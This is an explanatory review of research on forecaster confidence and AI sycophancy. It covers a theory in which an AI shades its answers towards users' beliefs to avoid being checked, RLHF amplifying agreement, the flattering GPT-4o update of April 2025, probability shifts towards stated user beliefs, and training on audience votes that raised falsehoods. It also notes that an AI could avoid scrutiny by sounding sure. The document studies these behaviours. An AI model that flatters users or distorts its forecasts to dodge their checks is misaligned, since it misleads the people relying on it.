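Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it only 22% of the time, and more than half never bought any. Out of five chances, they bought it an average of 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident. An overconfident adviser therefore benefited from being both more persuasive and less scrutinized. Participants who did buy feedback followed confident and unconfident advisers equally, but they may have been more careful people to begin with, since they chose to buy it.

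How an adviser expresses confidence also affects whether people later hold that confidence against them. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task with a cash prize. Half read what the candidates said about their own performance in a practice round. The other half watched videos in which the candidates only gave background about themselves, but the confident one spread out across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched and mumbled. Just over two-thirds of each group chose the confident candidate.

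Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Now 60% of those who had read a confident statement chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had only seen confident behaviour still chose the confident one. A repeat with a different task gave a similar result. Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by deniability, since someone who leans back in a chair hasn't claimed anything that could turn out false. In a later experiment, confident behaviour did count against people when it was clearly about their performance.

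Users may forgive an AI assistant more easily for a wrong answer written in an assured style, with no probability, than for a wrong "95%". This is an inference from research on posture and voice, and written style may work differently. If it is right, asking an AI for a probability would make it easier to hold to account.

### Do people dislike uncertain forecasts?

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that customers don't want certainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, they separated how sure the adviser seemed from how certain the advice was. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020) gives examples from a baseball game. An unsure adviser might say "I am not sure" before picking the Chicago Cubs to win. A confident adviser could give certain advice, by saying that the Cubs will win, or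 uncertain advice, by saying that they have a 57% chance.

Participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but they rated the 57% forecast at least as highly as the flat prediction. They also rated "more likely to win" and a range of scores at least as highly, but they rated a confident prediction qualified with "probably" lower. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice.

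These results don't contradict Price and Stone's, because the comparisons are different. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the more extreme ones. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction. A customer could prefer 57% to "the Cubs will win" and still prefer an exaggerated 80% to 57%. The studies show that forecasters don't have to claim certainty to be taken seriously, but not that customers would choose a calibrated number over an overconfident one.

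Their later work is closer to AI forecasting because the adviser was usually a statistical model. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants could earn money by predicting sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. Participants made their own prediction and then saw the adviser's. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Adding the range made people about three percentage points more likely to use the adviser's prediction instead of their own. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies, though often too small to be statistically significant.

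Honest ranges don't seem to put people off, but people don't seem very suspicious of misleading ones either. In one study, researchers made some baseball predictions worse by adding or subtracting five to eight hits. The effect of adding a range did not depend on whether the prediction had been altered, even though participants had seen the predictions and results for 15 earlier games. A provider could therefore give ranges that were much too narrow or in the wrong place and still seem more credible for including them.

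In another baseball study, showing participants how the statistical model had done on earlier games raised its use by nine points, about three times the effect of giving a range. Some of this increase may have come from participants learning from the earlier games how many hits to expect. An important difference between these studies and a conversation with an AI assistant is that the assistant gives reasons and responds to the user's opinion as well as stating a number.

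### Do buyers want accuracy?

Robin Hanson, the economist behind the blog Overcoming Bias, took the Kansas City stations that kept no record of their forecasts as evidence that sellers have little reason to supply accuracy because buyers have little demand for it. Television weather should be almost the best case for accuracy, because viewers watch the same person every day, care about the subject, and can check the forecast by looking out of the window. If they still care more about charm, Hanson saw little reason to expect them to track the accuracy of news reports or of their doctors and lawyers.

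Viewers may want accuracy but have no easy way to compare it. They can check whether it rained today, but to find the most accurate station they would have to write down every station's forecast for months, as the Eggleston family did. The stations might also differ little in accuracy, because most US forecasts start from the same government data. If so, it is sensible for viewers to choose the presenter they like.

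The second weight-guessing study by Sah and colleagues supports this reply. Participants with no feedback followed the confident adviser, but similar participants with free feedback followed the accurate one, so they did care about being right. The study also supports part of Hanson's argument, because few participants would pay for feedback, even though one early purchase could have paid for itself by showing whether to trust the adviser on the remaining photographs. People seem to value accuracy but spend too little on measuring it when nobody else does it for them.

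Buyers with a lot of money at stake may behave differently. Through their trading, investors rewarded accurate analysts at least as much as optimistic ones, and the analysts' employers could see the trading figures. Repeat business also helps. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that few people hire lawyers repeatedly, so clients go by an impressive office instead of a track record.

Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing as a description of how people buy forecasts now than as a claim about what they want. A station could test that claim by publishing its accuracy record next to a rival's. If viewers still ignored the records, the difficulty of finding this information could no longer explain why.

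### What happens when users check only surprising answers

In the weight-guessing study, participants had to decide whether to buy feedback before they saw the next piece of advice. A person using an AI assistant can read the answer before deciding whether to check it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, worked out how this could affect what a company trains its AI to say. In their theory, an AI can become sycophantic (move its answers towards what the user believes) even if it is not rewarded for agreeing or trained on user approval, a more familiar cause of sycophancy.

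A company advertises how well its AI does in a field such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about tax can't tell whether the AI is equally good at tax, and the company wants the user to think it is. In the theory, every answer is an estimate of some quantity. The AI knows the user's initial opinion and has some evidence of its own. Its honest answer is a weighted average of that opinion and the evidence. Cheng and Reshidi call the weight on the evidence the AI's precision, which is higher when the evidence is more reliable.

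Suppose a user expects the economy to grow by 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The company advertises a precision of 0.9, but its AI's precision in this field is only 0.6. If the evidence points to 4%, an AI as good as advertised would answer 3.8%, which is 90% of the way from 2% to 4%. The company's AI, if honest, would answer 3.2%. A more precise AI gives answers further from the user's expectation on average, so answers close to that expectation suggest a less precise AI. In the earlier merger example, by contrast, agreeing with the public view made a commentator look well informed.

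The company chooses a rule for turning the AI's honest estimates into published answers, much as it would through training, and the user knows the rule. The company's loss is the average fall in the user's log odds that the AI is as good as advertised:

loss = *D* + *D*₀ × average of *α* + average of *α*(*r* − *t*)² / (2*v*)

Here *t* is the AI's honest estimate, *r* is the published answer and *α* is the chance that the user checks it. The three parts work as follows:

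- *D* measures how differently the AI's answers are spread compared with those of an AI as good as advertised. It is zero if the spreads are identical. The company pays this part even if nobody checks anything, because answers that cluster too closely around users' opinions give the AI away.
- *D*₀ is the average cost of a check on an honest answer. The AI's evidence is weaker than advertised, so the truth tends to land farther from its answers. In the example, the variance of the truth around an honest answer is 0.4, instead of the advertised 0.1. This makes *D*₀ equal to ½(4 − 1 − ln 4), or 0.81. A fall of that size takes a user from 50% to about 31% sure that the AI is as good as advertised.
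- The last part is the extra cost of a check when the company has distorted the answer. It depends on the square of the distortion, and it is larger when *v*, the advertised remaining variance (0.1 here), is small.

Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never the company's best policy, no matter how users check it. The gain from a small enough distortion always exceeds the loss, as it does with shading under a Brier penalty.

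Their first theorem covers users who check every answer at the same rate. The company then does best to exaggerate, multiplying the distance between each honest answer and the user's opinion by a fixed factor above 1. With no checking, only *D* counts, and the company can reduce it to zero with a factor of √(0.9/0.6), or 1.22. The AI's answers are then about 22% farther from the user's opinion than they should be, so the honest 3.2% becomes 3.47%. If the user checks every answer, the best factor is about 1.04, and the AI says 3.25%. These are the losses when the user checks everything:

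| Published answers | Spread of answers (*D*) | Cost of checks on honest answers | Extra cost of distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.036 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.843 |
| 4% farther out | 0.023 | 0.807 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| 22% farther out | 0 | 0.807 | 0.152 | 0.958 |

The company gains very little from the 4% exaggeration, and the user loses little. Honesty is never quite optimal, but in this example constant checking makes the answers nearly honest.

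Now suppose the user tends to accept answers that match their opinion and to check those that surprise them. Staying close to the user's opinion now lets the AI avoid checks, which are costly even for honest answers. The second theorem says that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, every optimal rule makes some answers sycophantic, meaning closer to the user's opinion than the AI's honest estimate. In the example, a gap of just over 25 percentage points between the two rates of checking is enough, as long as the rate rises steeply as answers get more surprising. (This comes from their sufficient condition, which for a very steep rise requires *e* to the power of −0.81 times the gap to be less than √(0.6/0.9), or 0.82.)

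The same AI can flatter the user on some questions and exaggerate on others. Cheng and Reshidi compute a case where the AI's advertised precision is 0.97 and its actual precision is 0.3. The chance of a check rises from zero for expected answers to 25% for surprising ones, and the AI's answers are sycophantic about 85% of the time. When the evidence points far from the user's opinion, the AI exaggerates instead, because a bolder answer then hardly increases the chance of a check.

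By the third theorem, for any range of honest estimates over which checking rises with surprise, the AI will be sycophantic over the whole range if its advertised precision is high enough. An AI advertised as almost perfect has a lot to lose from a check, so avoiding checks matters more than looking bold. Sycophancy fades when the AI is nearly as good as advertised. It also fades when the AI knows very little, because it then has to spread out its answers to avoid repeating the user's opinion every time.

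The theory depends on some strong assumptions. The user and the company start with the same opinion, which is correct on average. The user knows the company's rule and draws the right conclusions from it. A check reveals the exact truth, and the user's pattern of checking is fixed in advance. The answers are estimates of quantities with bell-shaped uncertainty, and Cheng and Reshidi don't extend the results to probabilities, such as the chance that a company will default.

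They have no data on whether companies train their AIs this way or whether users check surprising answers more often. They cite a finding that AI models adopt a user's wrong answer more readily in international law than in elementary mathematics. The theory allows for differences between subjects, but an AI may be less likely to give up a correct answer in elementary mathematics because it is better at the subject. A better test would vary how often users check surprising answers while keeping the subject and the rewards for agreement the same. Participants in the weight-guessing study checked confident advisers less, which suggests that confidence also affects checking. An AI could therefore avoid scrutiny by sounding sure as well as by agreeing.

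### Rare, slow and ambiguous outcomes

Audiences can correct a forecaster only after they know what happened, and the experiments made this unusually easy. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% confident each time has about a one in three million chance of being wrong five times in a row, so the inaccurate advisers in the weight-guessing studies were easy to catch. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain when the true chance is 5% is much harder to catch. Five dry days in a row would happen 33% of the time if the true chance were 20% and 77% of the time if it were 5%, so a viewer would need a far longer record to tell which is right.

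Viewers may not notice when a forecaster overstates a small chance of rain, since a dry day after a 20% forecast seems normal. Viewers who complain only about unexpected rain will blame an honest forecaster more than one who exaggerates the chance of it.

If a station says a storm will hit and it doesn't, everyone can see the mistake, which is less obvious if the station gave the storm a 30% chance. The witness and weight-guessing experiments suggest that the station would also lose more trust after the definite warning. But neither experiment involved weather warnings, where people may forgive a false alarm because they know how much harm a missed storm could have done.

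When outcomes take a long time to arrive, a forecaster can benefit from seeming confident well before anyone can punish it for miscalibration. In the partner-choosing experiment, the confident candidate was ahead until the scores arrived. If a forecast takes five years to resolve, its provider can keep that advantage for five years. By then the customer may have moved on, or the provider may have replaced the AI system that made the forecast and can say the new one is better.

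Ambiguous outcomes give the forecaster an excuse. An adviser who says a product has "a real chance" of success can claim to have been right whatever happens, much like the candidate who only looked confident. Even an adviser who gives a clear 70% can still claim this after a single failure. The excuse gets weaker as forecasts accumulate, but only if someone has kept them and everyone agrees on what counted as success. The Providence restaurant owners who checked the snow forecasts were well placed to keep such a record, because anyone could measure the snow within days of the forecast.

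## What does training on user approval do to an AI's probabilities?

Cheng and Reshidi showed that an AI could become sycophantic even if nobody rewarded it for agreeing with its users. But developers often do reward agreement, usually unintentionally, because they train AI assistants partly on which answers people like. This training can make an AI agree too readily. A user's stated belief can also change the probabilities an AI gives, but it is much less clear that this training is the cause.

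### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. Preference training usually comes next. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people called raters choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much raters would probably like them. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from the original. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

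Under the usual method, the reward model uses the gap between two answers' scores to predict how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of one point corresponds to 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 points corresponds to 55%.

A model learns to agree with users from raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that raters may like an answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This is normally the case when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

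Raters also tend to judge an answer as soon as they have read it. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for training assistants on users' long-term well-being. They point out that judging immediately works well when success is visible at once, as with working computer code. It works badly for forecasts, because a rater who reads that a merger has a 70% chance of going through can judge the explanation, the tone and how close the number is to their own guess, but not whether 70% is right. The manager in the earlier example had the same problem with the analyst's forecast.

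### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when preference training makes sycophancy worse. In their analysis, a user has revealed a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Ideal training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(*βr*)

They prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(*βr*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If *β* is small, the outcome depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score.

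Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the gap is 0.2 points, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2*β*). This is what happens as the training pushes harder:

| *β* | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreeing with the mistake | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |

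A preference that is hard to notice in a single comparison can therefore turn an occasional fault into the usual answer. The effect is much smaller when the original model is sure of the facts. If the original model agreed with the mistake only 0.1% of the time, the same training with a *β* of 10 would raise that to 0.7%. The model can't be sure of the answer to most forecasting questions, so they leave more room for amplification.

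Strong training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3, so gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with a *β* of 1, the charming answers become so much more likely that agreement rises from 20% to 31%.

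A reward model can favour corrections even when raters prefer agreement most of the time, because its scores depend on the average log odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours corrections.

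Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. Their prompts were factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them all. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several generated answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

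Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among corrections. If *m*₁ is the smaller, there is no penalty. In the example with the 55% preference, *λ* is 0.2, which exactly cancels the gap. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original did, this correction produces the one closest to what ordinary preference training would have given. It stops training from adding sycophancy but leaves the original 20% in place. They did not test it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

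Penalising an AI for moving its forecasts towards a user's false belief would be hard, because nobody knows today whether a belief about next year's sales is false. A developer could penalise every movement towards the user's view, but some of that movement is justified. Developers can avoid the problem by training on questions whose outcomes are already known.

### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

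Human raters favour agreeable answers less than the simplest account of sycophancy suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models, and only 1.5 points in a collection designed to represent people in five countries.

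Much of this preference was reasonable, because it often appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not generally teach models to flatter. However, they did not train any models on these choices, and the example above shows that a small preference can have a large effect.

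Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which may favor agreement and flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), people and three AI judges chose between two answers to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy. One answer in each pair had added agreement and flattery. People chose that answer about half the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The judges were leading models of early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

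A well-meant marking guide for an AI judge can also make the model it trains more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write marking guides for 20 admirable values. The guide for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When they trained a small model with each guide, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the guide rewarded the opposite value and 37.9% with a neutral judge. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The study doesn't show how often developers write guides that increase sycophancy.

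### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong involved ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

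OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of fresh data and user memory, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The case is therefore good evidence that approval training can contribute to sycophancy, but little evidence of how much it contributed here.

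OpenAI's testing also failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These engagement metrics, which measure use or approval, looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it went ahead because users seemed to like the update. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and a test based on approval was unlikely to catch a fault that users approved of.

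OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if the user metrics looked good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with forecasts only if satisfaction were measured after users had learned what happened.

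### Do users prefer a sycophantic AI?

OpenAI's users were typical in liking what they saw. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how this affirmation affects users.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of the experiments. In one, 800 people each talked to an AI for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Half got a model that the researchers had made about as sycophantic as commercial models, and half got one that wasn't sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher for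 quality, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A separate experiment with 804 people and invented quarrels found the same 9% difference in quality ratings.

Each participant used only one of the models, so these are differences in ratings rather than choices between two products. Participants also gave their ratings right after the conversation, before they had experienced the consequences of the advice. Flattery is hard to detect in advice about quarrels because quarrels have no agreed right answer. It is similarly hard to detect in an unresolved forecast, but an investor who will lose money on a bad forecast has more reason to be suspicious than someone who wants reassurance about an argument with a friend.

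### How far does a user's belief move a probability?

An AI that gives probabilities can be sycophantic in small amounts. It can raise its forecast that a deal will close from 50% to 59%, rather than agree outright that it will. Nobody can tell from a single answer that this is flattery, and some of the increase may be justified.

Suppose an AI gives a negotiation a 40% chance of success, and a user taking part in it says "I think we'll reach a deal." If people in the user's position say this before 80% of the negotiations that succeed and 50% of those that fail, the remark multiplies the odds of success by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The AI should then raise its forecast to 52%. Staying at 40% would ignore evidence, and moving to 65% would give the remark too much weight. A test that treated any movement as sycophancy would penalise the correct answer.

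Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two by asking for the same probability in three ways. One task was to forecast how a conversation would end from its opening, such as whether two negotiators would reach a deal or an online debate would turn into a personal attack. The other tasks were to judge whether actions were moral and whether they were socially acceptable. In the neutral version, they asked the model to suppose that a relevant fact was true and give the probability. In the third-party version, a named person believed in the outcome because of that fact. The user version had the same wording, but with "I believe" instead of the named person's belief.

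The shift from the third-party version to the user version is the measure of sycophancy, since a stranger's opinion is also evidence. Atwell and colleagues measured it in log odds. The last column below converts their figures, assuming natural logarithms, into the effect on a 50% forecast:

| Model | Shift when a named person believes it | Further shift when the user believes it instead | What the user's shift does to 50% |
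|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08* | +0.07 | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.18* | +0.20 | 55% |
| Mistral (7B) | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08* | +0.62 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04* | +1.16 | 76% |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

All six models moved further towards a belief when the user held it than when a third party did. The size of the shift varied greatly between models and also depended on how the researchers asked. When they averaged five answers to each question, the smallest Llama model's user shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35. The third-party comparison matters because most of GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40 occurred no matter who held the belief.

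Adding a constant to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. That factor is 1.4 for Mistral's user shift and 1.07 for Claude Haiku's, both much smaller than the 4.75 it took to turn a 5% chance of rain into a 20% forecast.

The third-party version isn't a perfect control, because a user may know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does, and the AI should then give the user's view more weight. The prompts gave the models no particular reason to think the user knew more, but real conversations often would. Apart from the opinion, the neutral version also differs from the other two by presenting the fact as certain instead of as somebody's reason. This affects the shift for a named person but not the comparison between that person and the user.

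Atwell and colleagues did not report these shifts separately for each task, so the figures for forecasting alone could be larger or smaller. All six models were small or inexpensive.

Sycophancy was probably not the biggest problem with these probabilities. Before recalibration, the models' estimates had an average Brier score of 0.296, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.158. By comparison, shading a correct 50% forecast to 59% adds only about 0.008 to the expected score. A customer who receives the 59% forecast may still make a worse decision, even though the average score would barely change.

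Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Bayes' rule gives the probability that should follow from a model's own starting estimate and its own view of the evidence. Only two of the six models, both Llamas, gave answers significantly further from that probability in the user version than in the neutral version. Some answers had moved too little in response to the evidence, so a push towards the user's belief happened to bring them closer to it. This doesn't justify sycophancy, because a user with the opposite belief would have pushed them further from it.

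This kind of shading is also hard to detect when users hold opposite beliefs. Suppose an AI's best estimate is 50%, but it tells optimists 59% and pessimists 41%. If there are equally many of each, the errors cancel in the average, and evaluators could identify the cause only if they had a record of what each user believed.

### Does sycophancy training damage calibration generally?

Training an AI to agree might also affect its confidence when no user has expressed an opinion. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding an open model, Qwen3-8B, for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model earned a point for agreeing, lost one for contradicting, and could earn up to half a point more for confident language. A comparison version trained on correct answers to trivia questions instead. All the models then answered the same 1,000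 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology and world history.

The measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

| Model | Calibration error | 95% interval | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

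Agreement training raised the error by 0.6 percentage points. A difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time (*p* = 0.38), so the experiment found no clear effect, despite the paper's title. The intervals are wide enough that a change of a couple of points remains possible. Before this training, Qwen had corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled, and Sahoo suggests that longer or stronger training might overcome this tendency.

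Sahoo then applied a standard statistical correction to each model's probabilities. The agreement-trained model's error fell to 0.042, slightly above the 0.037 of the model trained on correct answers. Sahoo sees the difference as lasting damage from the agreement training. But the original model, which had no such training, had a higher error than both, at 0.060, so the difference is weak evidence of damage.

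The test questions contained no user opinions, so the experiment could not show whether the model would move its probabilities towards a user's view. It also measured the probability the model assigned internally to each answer instead of asking the model for a percentage. A model could remain well calibrated on an exam and still adjust the percentage it gives a customer towards what the customer hopes to hear. Sahoo cites earlier studies in which models were worse calibrated after preference training than before. Those studies concern preference training as a whole, and agreement is only one of the things that raters reward.

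### Training on what wins customers

A company could skip the raters and train its AI directly on what sells. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that got more votes. They also trained some models to predict the audience's comments.

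A further AI, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for falsehoods. This is how often it found them:

| Type of falsehood | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
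| Disinformation in campaign messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misrepresentation in sales pitches increased only slightly in absolute terms. Qwen's rate rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches in a thousand. Llama's largest rise was 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased more, nearly tripling to almost 5%. In Llama's posts, it fell by more than a quarter, even though the posts became more popular with the simulated audience.

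The sales results in "Moloch's Bargain" only partly support the idea behind its name, that models gain an advantage by becoming less honest. The version of Qwen that misrepresented products most often gained almost no advantage from training, which raised its win rate against the original model from 50% to just 50.08%. Llama's win rate rose to about 56%. El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. Those pitches may have been better in other ways, so this doesn't show that the falsehoods made people choose them.

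The experiment involved no probabilities. It is relevant to forecasting because training on customers' choices can increase false statements that nobody asked for, even in models instructed to be truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

### Would a client's hopes move a forecast?

Applying these findings to forecasting products is an inference. *BASIL* comes closest to a direct test, but it used stated beliefs, whereas a client more often hopes for a particular outcome. It also did not compare the same models before and after preference training, so it can't show that the training caused the shifts. The studies of preference training mostly measured agreement in words rather than changes in probabilities.

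There is better evidence that newer models respond to who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages in which a user made a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented and the answers were not probabilities, but a forecasting service that remembers its clients' plans and opinions would give its AI the same kind of information.

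To test whether an AI adjusts its forecasts to please users, it would be cleaner to vary what the user hopes than what the user believes. Someone who believes a deal will close may know something, but someone who merely wants it to close has given the AI almost no evidence, so the forecast should hardly move. A researcher could request the same forecast as a client who hopes for the deal, as one who dreads it and as one who expresses no view. Running the test on the same model before and after preference training would show whether the training was responsible for any differences. The researcher wouldn't have to wait for outcomes. If an AI tells the plaintiff in a lawsuit that the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, and on identical facts tells the defendant that the defendant has a 60% chance, the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong whatever the court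 decides.

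## How accurate are AI forecasters, and what do their rankings reward?

In late 2026, the best AI forecasters did about as well as the best humans in public forecasting tournaments, where entrants aren't told which answer anyone is hoping for. Companies that sell AI forecasts advertise their rankings, so it matters what earns a high one. A system that copied market prices would place respectably on one leading benchmark, and the prize rules of some tournaments slightly favour exaggerated forecasts.

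### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people chosen for their record of unusually accurate forecasts). Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

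The Forecasting Research Institute announced its main result in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would arise by chance 41% of the time. The equivalent figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%, so the case for their parity is weaker. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

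The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecast's Brier score. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores from the published data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price 0.100 (lower is better), so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's was −0.022 on its own set of questions.

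The institute then converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

This method assumes that market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders use AI, beating them today takes more skill than it did for the superforecasters.

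### Metaculus's live comparison

The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave and *p* is the probability the professionals gave. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season with a human team, and Metaculus's earlier reports give most of the intervals:

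| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0* |

*Calculated from the reported p-value.

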